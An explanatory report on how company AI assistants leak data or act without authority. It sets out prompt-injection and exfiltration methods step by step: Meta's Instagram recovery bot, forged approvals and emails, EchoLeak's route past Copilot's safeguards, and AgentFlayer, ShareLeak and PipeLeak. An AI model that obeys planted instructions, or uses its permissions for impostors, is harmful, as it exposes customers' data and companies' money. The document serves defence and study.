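# AI assistants in customer service and internal operations: confidentiality risks and honeypot monitoring

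## What can a company's AI assistant see and do?

An AI assistant is a language model that an organisation deploys to answer questions and carry out tasks for its customers or staff. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On its own it can only write, so companies connect it to their records and systems to let it find an order, quote the travel policy or pay out a refund. This connection also creates a risk that someone could manipulate the assistant into revealing confidential information or doing something that person has no authority to do.

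Honeypot monitoring is one way to detect such manipulation. A honeypot is a planted resource with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. A honeytoken is a honeypot made of data, such as a record for a fictitious customer. No genuine request leads to that record, so a company that sees its assistant open it has good reason to find out who made the request.

### The parts of an assistant

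Pellworth, an invented retailer, sells kitchenware online and employs 900 people. It runs two assistants. One answers customers in a chat window on the website. The other searches the company's email, files and personnel documents on behalf of staff. Both have the same parts.

The model comes from an AI developer, and Pellworth pays to use it. At the start of each conversation, the model has no information about Pellworth's customers except what Pellworth's software supplies as text. That text opens with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Retrieval adds to it by fetching documents or records for the model to read before it answers. A tool is a function that the assistant can call, such as one that looks up an order. Every tool runs under an account, which has a set of permissions in the company's systems, as an employee's login does.

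| | Customer-service assistant | Internal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Anyone who opens the chat window | Pellworth's employees |
| System prompt | Follow the returns policy; ask for the postcode before discussing an order | Answer from company documents and name the document |
| Retrieval | Help pages and policies | Email, shared files, personnel documents |
| Tools | Look up orders, change contact details, issue refunds | Search |
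| Account | One service account with access to every customer's orders | The account of the employee who asks |

Suppose a customer, Ana Brandt, writes that her kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and her postcode, and asks for her money back. Pellworth's software, an ordinary program between the chat window and the model, assembles one long text containing the system prompt, a description of each tool, the help page on damaged goods that the retrieval step found, and Ana's message. The model reads this and produces the name of the order-lookup tool and the order number in a fixed format. Nothing happens in the order system until the software recognises the format and runs the lookup under the service account (an account that belongs to a program rather than a person). The software then adds the result to the text.

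That result is the whole order record, with Ana's name, address, email and telephone number, the price she paid, and a note from the courier. The model reads the longer text and produces a second tool call, for a £38 refund, which the software passes to the payment system. Once the payment system confirms the refund, the model writes the reply that Ana sees.

The model was therefore given more information than Ana saw. The reply she received mentions a refund, but a differently worded question could also have revealed the telephone number and the courier's note. This is harmless as long as the person using the chat is Ana.

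It matters whether the user is really Ana because the assistant's service account can open any customer's order, since Pellworth cannot know in advance who will write. Ana herself has no login to the order database, so there has to be a check that the order belongs to the person asking. Pellworth could have programmed its software to refuse any lookup outside the signed-in customer's own orders, whatever anyone typed in the chat. Instead, it used the system prompt to instruct the model to ask for the postcode, so the check is only as reliable as the model's compliance. An assistant in this position can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program induced to use its broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The usual precaution is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs.

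The internal assistant works in the same way but relies mostly on retrieval. When a warehouse manager asks what Pellworth agreed with its courier firm about late deliveries, the search tool looks through email and shared files for passages close in meaning to the question, and the model summarises the best few. The search runs with the manager's own permissions, so the answer can draw only on documents the manager could have opened directly. Other companies run these searches under one shared account with broad access, so the software has to work out separately what each employee may see.

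### Instructions and data in one stream

In Ana's case, the model read a system prompt written by Pellworth, a message from Ana and a courier's note written by a driver. A human clerk would take instructions from Pellworth, requests from Ana and only information from the driver, but a language model has no reliable way to tell these sources apart.

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the British government's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programs use the SQL language to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, somebody types a database command into a web form that asks for, say, a surname. A carelessly written website passes the entry to the database, which executes it. Programmers have known about the attack for nearly 30 years and have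 a proper fix, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database then treats whatever arrives for the blank as data, even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no separate slot of this kind. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and computes a likely continuation. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". He gives the example of a recruitment system in which a model is instructed to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker writes something the assistant will later read, rather than manipulating it directly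 in conversation. At Pellworth, the courier's note could contain such a line, and so could any outside email that the internal assistant's search might return.

Developers try to teach models to distinguish instructions from data. They mark which parts of the text are data, train models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document that resembles an instruction, and run detectors over incoming material. David C, who calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", accepts that some of these techniques make attacks harder. But he regards them all as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

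This argument is based on how models work, and tests are needed to measure how often an attack succeeds. A model that follows one planted instruction in ten thousand and a model that follows one in two are both confusable in David C's sense, but a company would feel very differently about deploying them. The argument is more useful for working out the worst case. If the model's output can trigger a tool, an attacker who controls the output can use that tool, and David C advises designers to assess the damage as though they had given the attacker the tool directly. Pellworth should therefore ask what a stranger could do with the order lookup, the contact-details form and the refund button while logged in as the service account.

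### Breaches and unauthorised actions

A confidentiality breach occurs when information reaches someone who is not entitled to it. It is a breach if a man who knows his former partner's order number persuades Pellworth's assistant to read out the delivery address, even though no record changes. An unauthorised action is a change or transaction that the person behind it had no right to make, such as a new address on somebody else's account or a refund for a kettle that arrived intact. The false refund costs Pellworth money but doesn't disclose any information.

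An unauthorised action can cause a breach even when the assistant reveals no personal data. Suppose an attacker poses as Ana, claims to have lost access to an old email account, and asks the assistant to put a new email address on file. The assistant makes the change. The attacker then goes to the website's login page and reports a forgotten password. The site sends a reset link to the new email address, and the attacker sets a new password and can read Ana's order history, home address and telephone number. The login and password reset systems work as intended throughout. A filter that scans the assistant's replies for personal data would not detect the attack, because the replies contain none.

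A breach can also enable an action, since a postcode leaked in one conversation will satisfy the identity check in the next. With some tools, the action is itself the breach. An assistant that can send email can disclose a document by sending it, which is a simple case of exfiltration, the movement of confidential data to someone not entitled to it. Pellworth's internal assistant has no tool for sending anything, which removes the most obvious means of exfiltration but not necessarily all of them.

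Pellworth can reverse a refund or restore an email address, but it cannot take back a home address once a stranger has read it. Breaches are also harder to spot than improper refunds. Refunds pass through the accounts, where somebody may eventually query an unusual run of them, but a lookup made for an impostor leaves the same kind of log entry as a genuine one. A honeytoken, in this case a record for a customer who does not exist, is meant to expose such lookups, because nobody has a genuine reason to look that customer up.

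### How widely companies use assistants

Official surveys mostly count all kinds of AI, not just assistants, but two published in June 2026 include figures for chatbots. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026*, 21% of large businesses (250 or more employees) reported using AI for customer service chatbots, compared with 7% of medium-sized businesses, 6% of small ones, and 4% of sole traders and businesses with up to nine employees. These percentages exclude the minority of businesses that handle no digital data. The interviews took place between October 2025 and January 2026.

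Similarly, Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Canadian businesses had used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the previous 12 months, three times the share two years earlier. Of those businesses, 28.2% had used virtual agents or chatbots. Multiplying the two figures gives about 5% of all businesses, and the same calculation gives 14% for businesses with 100 or more employees.

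Neither set of figures measures what the chatbots can do. Some presumably answer questions about opening hours without using customer records, so the share of businesses whose assistants have tools like Pellworth's will be lower than these figures. But large companies have more customers, so the share of customers who meet an assistant is probably well above the share of businesses that run one.

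The available figures for the United States are broader. In early May 2026, 19.8% of businesses were using AI in some business function, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees but only about 14% in retail, so a retailer like Pellworth is ahead of most others in its trade. The share among large firms has since risen to 40.7%, averaged over six rounds of the survey, according to software developer Simon Willison's chart of the Bureau's October release in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that firms with AI use it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), so customer service ranks somewhere below those.

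Internal use is more common. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of American employees, 49% said in August that their organisation had integrated AI tools, and 32% used AI at work at least a few times a week. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) reports from Gallup's second-quarter data that 49% of employees who use AI use it for search or research, which includes searching the public web as well as company files. UK government data is a better guide to what assistants can reach. The government asked businesses that use AI whether their AI tools are integrated into existing systems, such as office software or customer records, and 57% of the large businesses said yes. Since 82% of large businesses use AI, nearly half of all large businesses have AI inside at least some of the systems where they keep their documents and data.

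Estimates of overall AI adoption vary widely depending on who is asked. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026, and 18% used large language models. It also cites research based on senior executives' answers, which put the share of British firms using at least one AI technology at 71%. Among working people in Great Britain, 55% told the ONS that they used AI for work or education. Employees who use AI tools independently of their employer may explain part of the gap between the ONS's business and worker figures. Such tools generally hold only the company data that an employee pastes into them, and the company may have no record of the exchange.

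Few businesses have set rules for what their AI may read. In the UK government's survey, 17% of businesses that use AI had any policy or guidelines on it, formal or informal, and 62% of those said the policy covered AI's access to their data and files, or roughly one AI-using business in ten. Among large businesses, 56% have a formal written policy, so the share would be about a third if 62% of those policies also covered access.

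## How do strangers get a customer-service assistant to act for them?

Direct manipulation means getting an assistant to misbehave through what one says to it in the conversation. Some attackers rely on clever wording, but in customer service the request is often one the assistant should grant to the right person. Pellworth wants its assistant to put a new email address on Ana Brandt's account when Ana asks. A stranger posing as Ana may use exactly the same words, and the harm comes from the failure to establish who typed them.

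### Claims and evidence

An identity check needs a claim and evidence for it. Ana makes the claim when she gives her name and order number, and her postcode is the evidence. Security engineers call checking that evidence authentication. A postcode is poor evidence because a neighbour or a former partner knows it too. Authorisation is a separate decision about what the authenticated person may do, such as see Ana's orders but nobody else's.

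Further questions in the chat can't remove this weakness entirely, because anyone who knows a fact can type it, and the model receives the same text whoever types it. Better evidence comes from outside the conversation. If Ana has signed in to the website, Pellworth's software can identify her account before she writes anything. Alternatively, the software can send a one-time code to the email address on file. Repeating the code shows that the person in the chat can open Ana's mailbox. This only works if the address was on file before the conversation began.

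Account recovery is harder, because a customer who has lost the password cannot sign in, and one who has also lost the mailbox cannot receive a code. The company then has to turn away some genuine customers or accept weaker evidence. Meta moved towards easier recovery in late 2025. Its *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes better recognition of a user's familiar devices and locations, "simpler verification" and an optional selfie video. Meta also reported that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. That rate doesn't measure how many impostors the process lets in.

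Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security (2026) that AI bots are as eager to help as human agents and as vulnerable to persuasion and trickery. But when a trick works on one human agent, the next caller who tries it may reach a more suspicious colleague. Every customer reaches the same assistant, so a request that works once will probably work for anyone who hears about it.

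### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it was rolling out an AI support assistant across Facebook and Instagram. The company promised that the assistant would resolve account problems from start to finish, and listed resetting passwords among the things it could do or would soon be able to do. Meta had also begun to offer the assistant to people who could not log in, starting with select cases in the US and Canada.

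On 31 May, instructions for taking over Instagram accounts through the assistant began to spread on the messaging service Telegram. The next day, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* described a video of the method. The attacker used a VPN (a service that hides a user's real location) to appear to be near the account owner's home, and asked the assistant to link a new email address to the account. According to a press account quoted in Schneier's *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (2026), the assistant then sent a verification code to the new address. The attacker repeated the code in the chat, and a button appeared for resetting the password without the old password or access to the owner's mailbox.

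The code proved only that the attacker could read mail sent to an address they had just supplied, although it made the exchange look like an identity check. The apparent location was also weak evidence, because people often know where the owners of well-known accounts live.

According to Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), attackers took over the accounts of the cosmetics retailer Sephora, a senior US Space Force official and the security researcher Jane Manchun Wong, along with the dormant Obama White House account. They posted pro-Iranian images on some of the accounts. They also targeted very short usernames, which people buy and sell, and estimated that the ones they took could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

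Meta's filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, a total not limited to the United States. The breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. That is an average of about 450 accounts a day over 45 days, though attackers may have taken most of them towards the end, as word spread. The total is probably a little too high, because it presumably follows the definition in Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska. There, Meta counted users whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. It called its figure of 37 Nebraskans an upper bound because some may have been genuine owners recovering their own accounts.

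Sources give different dates for the end of the takeovers. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, gives 31 May as the last day. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, says they ended in the first week of June. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026) mentions reports of attacks after Meta had announced a fix. Some owners may not have noticed until June that an attacker had entered their account in May, which would explain part of the difference.

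An attacker who got into an account could see the owner's email address or phone number, date of birth, posts, direct messages, activity history and linked accounts. Meta told Nebraska that it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had looked at. Direct messages also contain what other people wrote to the owner, and a count of hijacked accounts does not include those people.

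Meta disabled the support tool, and with it the faulty code, on the day it discovered the attacks, and cancelled every outstanding reset link the code had produced. It required a security check for access to the affected accounts and told their owners to choose new passwords. Meta said that before relaunching the tool, it would make the recovery system compare the email address a person gives with the one on the account. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

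According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset the password could log in only if the owner had not switched on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. The attackers had said the same, Krebs on Security reported. Early reports got this wrong. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* on 1 June that changing the email address allowed attackers to complete two-factor authentication. The emailed code in the video may have caused the confusion, because it looks like a second factor.

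### Was the chatbot tricked?

Most of the press reported that hackers had fooled the chatbot. Whittaker wrote that they had "repeatedly tricked" it into taking control of accounts. But Meta wrote in its letter that the "tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", and that another part of the program, "a separate code path", had failed to check that the email address belonged to the account.

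The two accounts imply different remedies. If the attackers' wording led the model to break a rule, a model better at resisting such wording would have stopped them. If the system did not compare the addresses, the wording hardly mattered, and an ordinary web form would have produced the same reset link from the same request.

The facts mostly support Meta's account of the cause. The request in the video was short and plain, with no attempt to override the assistant's instructions. Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection, and that Meta's mistake was connecting a support bot to a process that could complete an entire account recovery in one go. Meta's planned fix is also a change to the recovery system, and Meta mentions no change to the model.

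Attackers used the same method on accounts with and without two-factor authentication, but could enter only those without it. Where it was on, logging in required something the assistant couldn't supply. This rough natural experiment shows that a check outside the model was enough to keep attackers out, though a more cautious model might also have stopped them.

However, "functioned as intended" is generous, because a recovery tool is meant to return accounts to their owners and this one sent reset links to strangers. Meta had also offered its users a single assistant, so they have no reason to care which component failed. The letter does not specify what the model's instructions were. If Meta had told the model to refuse unfamiliar addresses and the model did not refuse them, the press was partly right. The letter also differs slightly from the video. In the video, the attacker asks to link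 a new address to the account, while the letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address not on the account. If linking the address was a separate action, a second check may have been missing as well.

Schneier expects that Meta has blocked this tactic, but that there are many others which nobody can block as a class. He concludes that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this job. His argument is strong against any design in which the model decides whether the person in the chat owns the account. It is much weaker if the model only collects the request and ordinary code makes the decision, because the model needs no more trust than a web form. Meta's letter describes a system of the second kind that lacked the decisive comparison. The case is therefore good evidence of what happens when an assistant has powerful tools and a check is missing, but poor evidence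 of how easily people can persuade a language model.

On either reading, the assistant was a confused deputy, because it had permission to start resets and used it for people who had no right to one. Each takeover would have looked much like a successful recovery in Meta's records, which may be why the company took six weeks to notice. A decoy account would have helped only if an attacker had happened to choose it.

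### Weaknesses in other companies' assistants

Meta's missing check is one of several ways an identity check can fail. Intigriti, which runs a platform where businesses pay researchers to report security flaws, published a wider collection of these failures in September 2026. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in such payments, called bounties, over a few weekends without automated scanning tools. Companies seldom pay for flaws they don't think are real, so the bounties are decent evidence that working products had these weaknesses. They don't show how common the weaknesses are, because the total leaves out assistants that resisted attack.

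**Forged sender addresses.** Some of the assistants answered email as well as chat and treated the sender's address as proof of identity. The sender supplies the address shown in an email, as with the return address on an envelope. Mail systems can detect many forgeries, but one company's validation was flawed, and a message in a customer's name led its assistant to send that customer a phishing email (a fraudulent message designed to obtain passwords or money) from the company's real support address. Where an assistant could also read billing statements or edit profiles, a stranger could use the same weakness to make it do so. In some instances, the researchers could have a copy of the confidential reply sent to themselves.

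Stricter checks on email help, but a message can pass all of them even though the customer didn't write it. An out-of-office reply, for example, comes from the customer's real mailbox, and the researchers showed that an attacker can influence what it contains. The company's own accounts can be exposed in a similar way. An assistant that handles a support inbox may see login codes that other services send there. The researchers describe how an attacker can forge a message from such a service to prepare the assistant to pass on a genuine code that arrives later.

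An attacker can sometimes sign in with their own email address and still get someone else's data. Email standards permit some unusual address formats, and two programs may interpret the same address as belonging to different people. In one of Intigriti's cases, the mail system recognised the attacker's address, while the program that fetched customer records read the same string as the victim's address and returned the victim's profile. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire note that neither program was technically wrong. The language model played very little part, since the assistant only passed the string from one program to the other. A company can prevent this by linking the session to one internal account number when the customer signs in and using only that number for later lookups, so that nothing the customer types can select a different account.

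The same kind of mismatch weakened a limit on guesses. One assistant allowed only a few attempts at a one-time code, but its counter treated a variant spelling of an address as a new address, which gave the researchers three more attempts. At another company, one program treated an offer number as a file location. The researchers used this to replace the real offer with their own file, and the assistant read out a discount code from it.

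A company may protect its chat assistant well and its telephone line badly, although both give access to the same account. The researchers list three common checks on automated phone lines. The first is the caller's number, which a caller can fake. The second is a booking reference, a billing postcode or the last four digits of the caller's US Social Security number. The third is a code sent by email. In one case the researchers took over an account by guessing the four Social Security digits.

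There are 10,000 possible combinations of four digits, so three guesses have a 0.03% chance of success. That risk is tolerable if the account then locks. But if the phone line restarts the count with every call, a caller who never repeats a guess can try 3,000 combinations in 1,000 calls, which gives a 30% chance of success. The limit protects the account only if the company counts failures per account across all channels.

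An attacker can sometimes get an assistant to act by forging an employee's approval. Many companies require a member of staff to agree before an assistant takes a costly step. In one of Intigriti's cases, the assistant relied on the email thread to check for that approval. Support software often rebuilds a conversation from the earlier messages quoted beneath a reply, but anyone who writes an email can also write the quoted part. The researchers included a quoted approval that appeared to come from the company. The support software displayed it as a message from staff, and the assistant went ahead with a $4,200 refund. The attacker didn't need to pose as another customer, only as an employee.

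The most direct safeguard is to have a person review each request and approve the assistant's response, but this fails if the person and the assistant see different content. An email can contain both a formatted version and a plain-text version, and the two need not match. In the researchers' example, the reviewer sees an ordinary request for a password reset while the assistant reads the other version, which contains an instruction. This is an example of the indirect prompt injection that David C describes. An attacker's server can also return one image to a person and a different one to an assistant. Reviewers may also misjudge a source they can see. In another demonstration, an assistant offered a customer a nonexistent promotional code and cited a page on the company's own website. The page was a forum comment that the researchers had posted, but on the reviewer's screen the citation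 looked like any other internal document.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire conclude that human oversight doesn't make a system inherently safer. Their examples support the slightly narrower claim that approval gives little protection when the attacker supplies the reviewer's information. A reviewer who sees the proposed action itself, with the account and amount as they appear in the company's records, is much harder to mislead.

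### A forged approval at Pellworth

Suppose Pellworth lets customers continue a chat by email, and the system prompt requires a supervisor to approve any refund above £100. A customer who bought a £640 stand mixer writes in and falsely claims that it has stopped working. Below the message, the customer adds a forged earlier reply in which a supervisor agrees to a full refund.

Pellworth's software adds the email to the model's input. The rule requires an approval and the input contains what looks like one, so the model produces a tool call for a £640 refund. With no further check, the software passes the call to the payment system and the customer receives the money.

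The place to stop this is between the tool call and the payment system. Before passing on any refund above £100, the software could search Pellworth's refund database for a signed-in supervisor's approval of that order and amount. The forged approval appears only in an email, so the software would find no match, hold the refund, and add the case to a supervisor's queue. The check works even if the forgery has misled the model, and it doesn't require a program that recognises forgeries.

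Pellworth could still build the check badly. If the refund tool had a box marked "approved" for the model to tick, the forged email could lead the model to tick it. If an approval did not name the order and the amount, or stayed valid after use, a customer could use a genuine approval for a £110 saucepan on the mixer. When the case reaches the supervisor, the screen should show the order and its history from Pellworth's own records, not just the email and the model's summary.

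Smaller refunds would still go through without a supervisor. A customer who made false claims of £100 on each of six orders would collect £600, unless the software also kept a running total for each customer.

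## How can text that an assistant reads take control of it?

The attackers who took over Instagram accounts had to open a chat with Meta's assistant. With indirect prompt injection, the attacker only has to plant text that the assistant will read, and an unsuspecting employee or customer triggers the attack by asking an ordinary question. Strangers can therefore attack internal assistants that they could never manipulate directly because they have no login.

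### A leak that starts with an email

Pellworth's internal assistant has no tool for sending anything, but it can still leak data to an outsider. Suppose someone at a rival retailer wants to know what Pellworth pays for cast-iron pans. They pose as a foundry and email one of Pellworth's buyers an offer of samples. Most of the email is an ordinary sales letter, but one paragraph contains instructions to end any summary of pan suppliers with a picture from a certain web address, and to include the current prices in that address. The buyer skims the email and forgets about it.

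Two weeks later, she asks the assistant which supplier offers the best price on pans. The search returns both Pellworth's agreement with its current supplier and the foundry's email, because both are about pans. The model reads them and, for the reason David C gave, may follow the email's strange paragraph as if the buyer had written it.

If the model follows the instruction, the answer on the buyer's screen includes a picture, or the empty outline of one. Her browser requests the picture automatically, as browsers do on most web pages. The picture's address begins with the name of a server the attacker runs, and the rest can be any text, in this case the prices. The server doesn't need to hold a picture, because it logs every address requested from it and the attacker can read the prices in the log.

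The buyer was entitled to see the agreement, the assistant searched with her permissions, and the browser only loaded a picture. The assistant was still a confused deputy, because it was working for an attacker who had never used it. The attacker needs some luck, since the email has to get past the spam filter and resemble a question that somebody later asks. But emails cost almost nothing, so an attacker can send many on different subjects.

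### The three conditions for theft

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together allow this kind of theft: reading private data, taking in text that an attacker could have written, and having some way to communicate with the outside world. Pellworth's internal assistant has all three, although the last is easy to overlook.

| Condition | Where Pellworth's internal assistant meets it | How to remove it | What staff lose |
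|---|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | Search covers contracts, email and personnel documents | Search only published policies | Most of the reason for having the assistant |
| Exposure to untrusted text | Search returns email from outside the company | Leave outside email out of the search | Answers about suppliers, couriers and customers |
| A way to send data out | The browser loads pictures from any address in an answer | Show answers as plain text | Pictures and working links |

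Removing any one of these three conditions stops the theft of the pan prices. If the assistant cannot open the supplier agreement, it has no prices to put in the web address. If the search excludes outside email, the model never reads the foundry's paragraph. If answers appear as plain text, the buyer sees a strange web address, but her browser doesn't request it.

In this table, giving up the third condition loses the least, but it is hard to be sure that it has been removed. Willison points out that an assistant can pass on stolen data by calling another company's service, loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. It is also hard to be sure that the second condition has been removed. If the buyer saves the foundry's brochure to a shared folder, a search that excludes outside email will still find the attacker's text.

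The three conditions apply to data theft, and an assistant that doesn't meet all of them can still do harm. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer's account, with instructions in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could then present a convincing, personalised phishing message inside the bank's app. This didn't require any data to leave the bank. An unauthorised action, such as a refund prompted by a line in a courier's note, doesn't require data to leave either.

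### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

The best-documented case of prompt injection against an internal assistant is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is built into Microsoft's office software and can read the emails and files that the employee using it can read. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public reports, but they did not run it themselves.

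The attacker had no account at the target company and could only email one of its employees. The rest of the attack worked like the theft of the pan prices, except that Microsoft had put three safeguards in place.

The first was a classifier, a program that scans incoming text for attempts to instruct Copilot. It would have caught an email that told Copilot to ignore its instructions. Aim's researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The email also asked, supposedly for compliance reasons, that the answer not mention the email. An employee who later asked Copilot about a project would therefore see no sign that an outside email had influenced the answer.

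The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In Markdown, a link's web address can appear right beside the words that the reader clicks or lower down, like a footnote. The filter recognised only the first form, so a footnote-style link could leak data if the employee clicked it. To avoid needing a click, the researchers used the footnote form for an image, which the employee's browser would try to load automatically.

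The third safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load material. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of web pages was, and it would fetch any address it received. The researchers had the image request go to this service, with the attacker's address and the stolen data inside it, and the service forwarded the data to the attacker's server. The preview service was a second confused deputy, because it had permission to contact websites that the browser could not.

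Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click on anything. The attack does require the employee to ask Copilot something that leads it to retrieve the email, but that is weak protection in a company where people are meant to use Copilot every day.

Only the first of the three safeguards depended on recognising a malicious instruction. The other two were ordinary web security, and they failed because a notation was overlooked and a service on the trusted list did more than it should have. Reddy and Gujral expect that a strict content security policy would have stopped the leak even with the model fully under the attacker's influence, but that labelling outside text as untrusted would not have been enough. They did not test these defences, but their reasoning fits how the attack worked.

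Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no case of anyone using the flaw against a customer.

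Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used prompt injection to steal data from a working product. This is too strong if it implies a victim, since the data left Copilot only in controlled research. The attack's novelty is also debatable. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended version of one that researchers had already shown in a dozen products, usually with a link that the user had to click. He lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. EchoLeak differed by getting past several working defences in a row without needing a click.

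Willison adds that the vendors fixed almost all of these flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data got out. But the assistant still reads untrusted text alongside private data, so anyone who finds another route can attack again. Researchers demonstrated this with Copilot in 2026, using an attack that began with a link to a genuine Microsoft address. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, Copilot could treat text in the link as an instruction, search the user's data and send the results out through Bing's image search. EchoLeak had used Teams in much the same way. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

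*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced on 3 December 2026 that the security company Cato Networks had found three more zero-click ways to get data out of Copilot. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaws Allow Zero-Click Data Theft* (Tamilselvan, 2026) describes a three-step attack that begins with an unread email and puts at risk the victim's email and the files in Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint.

### Customer-service assistants that read email and forms

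An assistant that serves the public meets two of Willison's conditions by design, because it reads what strangers write and replies to them. So the company can only limit the private data that the assistant can reach. That is harder with a shared inbox because no customer is signed in, and companies often give the assistant broad access so that it can work out who is writing.

Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents, demonstrated this risk in 2025 with a simplified replica of an assistant that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for making assistants without writing code. McKinsey's assistant, which Microsoft had presented in a promotional video in late October 2024, read incoming customer requests, looked up missing details in customer databases and forwarded each request to the right member of staff. CX Today's *A Customer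 Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that Zenity connected its replica to a Salesforce sandbox, a test version of the software in which many companies keep their customer records.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the attack, which needed only a few emails to the assistant's inbox. The researchers first got the assistant to email them the names of its tools and the files it could consult. One of these files listed which employee looked after which customer. In the next email they asked for that file by name, and the assistant replied with the whole file, which had about ten rows in the replica. Then they told it how to use its Salesforce tool and where to send the results. The reply contained dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in one email.

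These emails are on the border between direct manipulation and indirect injection, since the attacker is also the person the assistant replies to. The attack was simple because the assistant had permission to write emails as part of its ordinary job, and nothing restricted the recipients. The attacker therefore didn't need to disguise stolen data as part of a web address.

Zenity attacked a replica of McKinsey's assistant and took no real customer's data. McKinsey may have had protections that the replica lacked, and Zenity has products to sell. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) calls Zenity's findings sobering, although the specialist who wrote it is openly suspicious of overhyped security reports. Microsoft's response also supports the findings. The company confirmed the behaviour in March 2025, rated it critical, released a fix on 24 April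 and paid Zenity $8,000.

According to Zenity's tests, the fix relied mainly on classifiers that recognise malicious emails, and Zenity expected attacks with other wordings to get through. It advised letting only specified addresses trigger an assistant. This suits an inbox for known business partners, but not one for the general public, which has to accept mail from new senders. De Ceukelaire's forged messages also show that even a familiar sender address can be faked.

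In 2026, the security company Capsule Security reported two similar attacks, ShareLeak and PipeLeak, that began in web forms. ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, which Zenity had also tested. The attacker typed instructions into a SharePoint form, and an assistant that processed the form could treat them as its own. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the assistant could then use the actions connected to it to send customer data to the attacker's email address. The ShareLeak flaw appeared in the public catalogue on 22 January 2026, nine months after Microsoft fixed the flaw Zenity found.

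PipeLeak affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI assistants. Companies that use Salesforce often have a website form where potential customers, known as leads, can leave their details and a question. Anyone can fill it in without logging in, and the entry goes straight into the customer database. Capsule put instructions in such an entry. When an Agentforce assistant later read the entry, it fetched lead records with a tool intended for that purpose, as Claw Times reports, and emailed them out. Both companies have patched the flaws.

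PipeLeak was the second of three attacks on Agentforce within a year that started from a lead form, each of which sent data out by a different route. In September 2025, the security company Noma had disclosed a flaw called ForcedLeak, for which the attacker wrote instructions in the form's description field. Salesforce already restricted the web addresses that its assistants could contact, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that the list of trusted domains included one whose registration had expired, which Noma bought for $5. In response, Salesforce released patches that prevent assistants from sending output to untrusted addresses, a spokesperson told Salesforce Ben. PipeLeak instead sent data out by email, which a list of trusted web addresses does not block.

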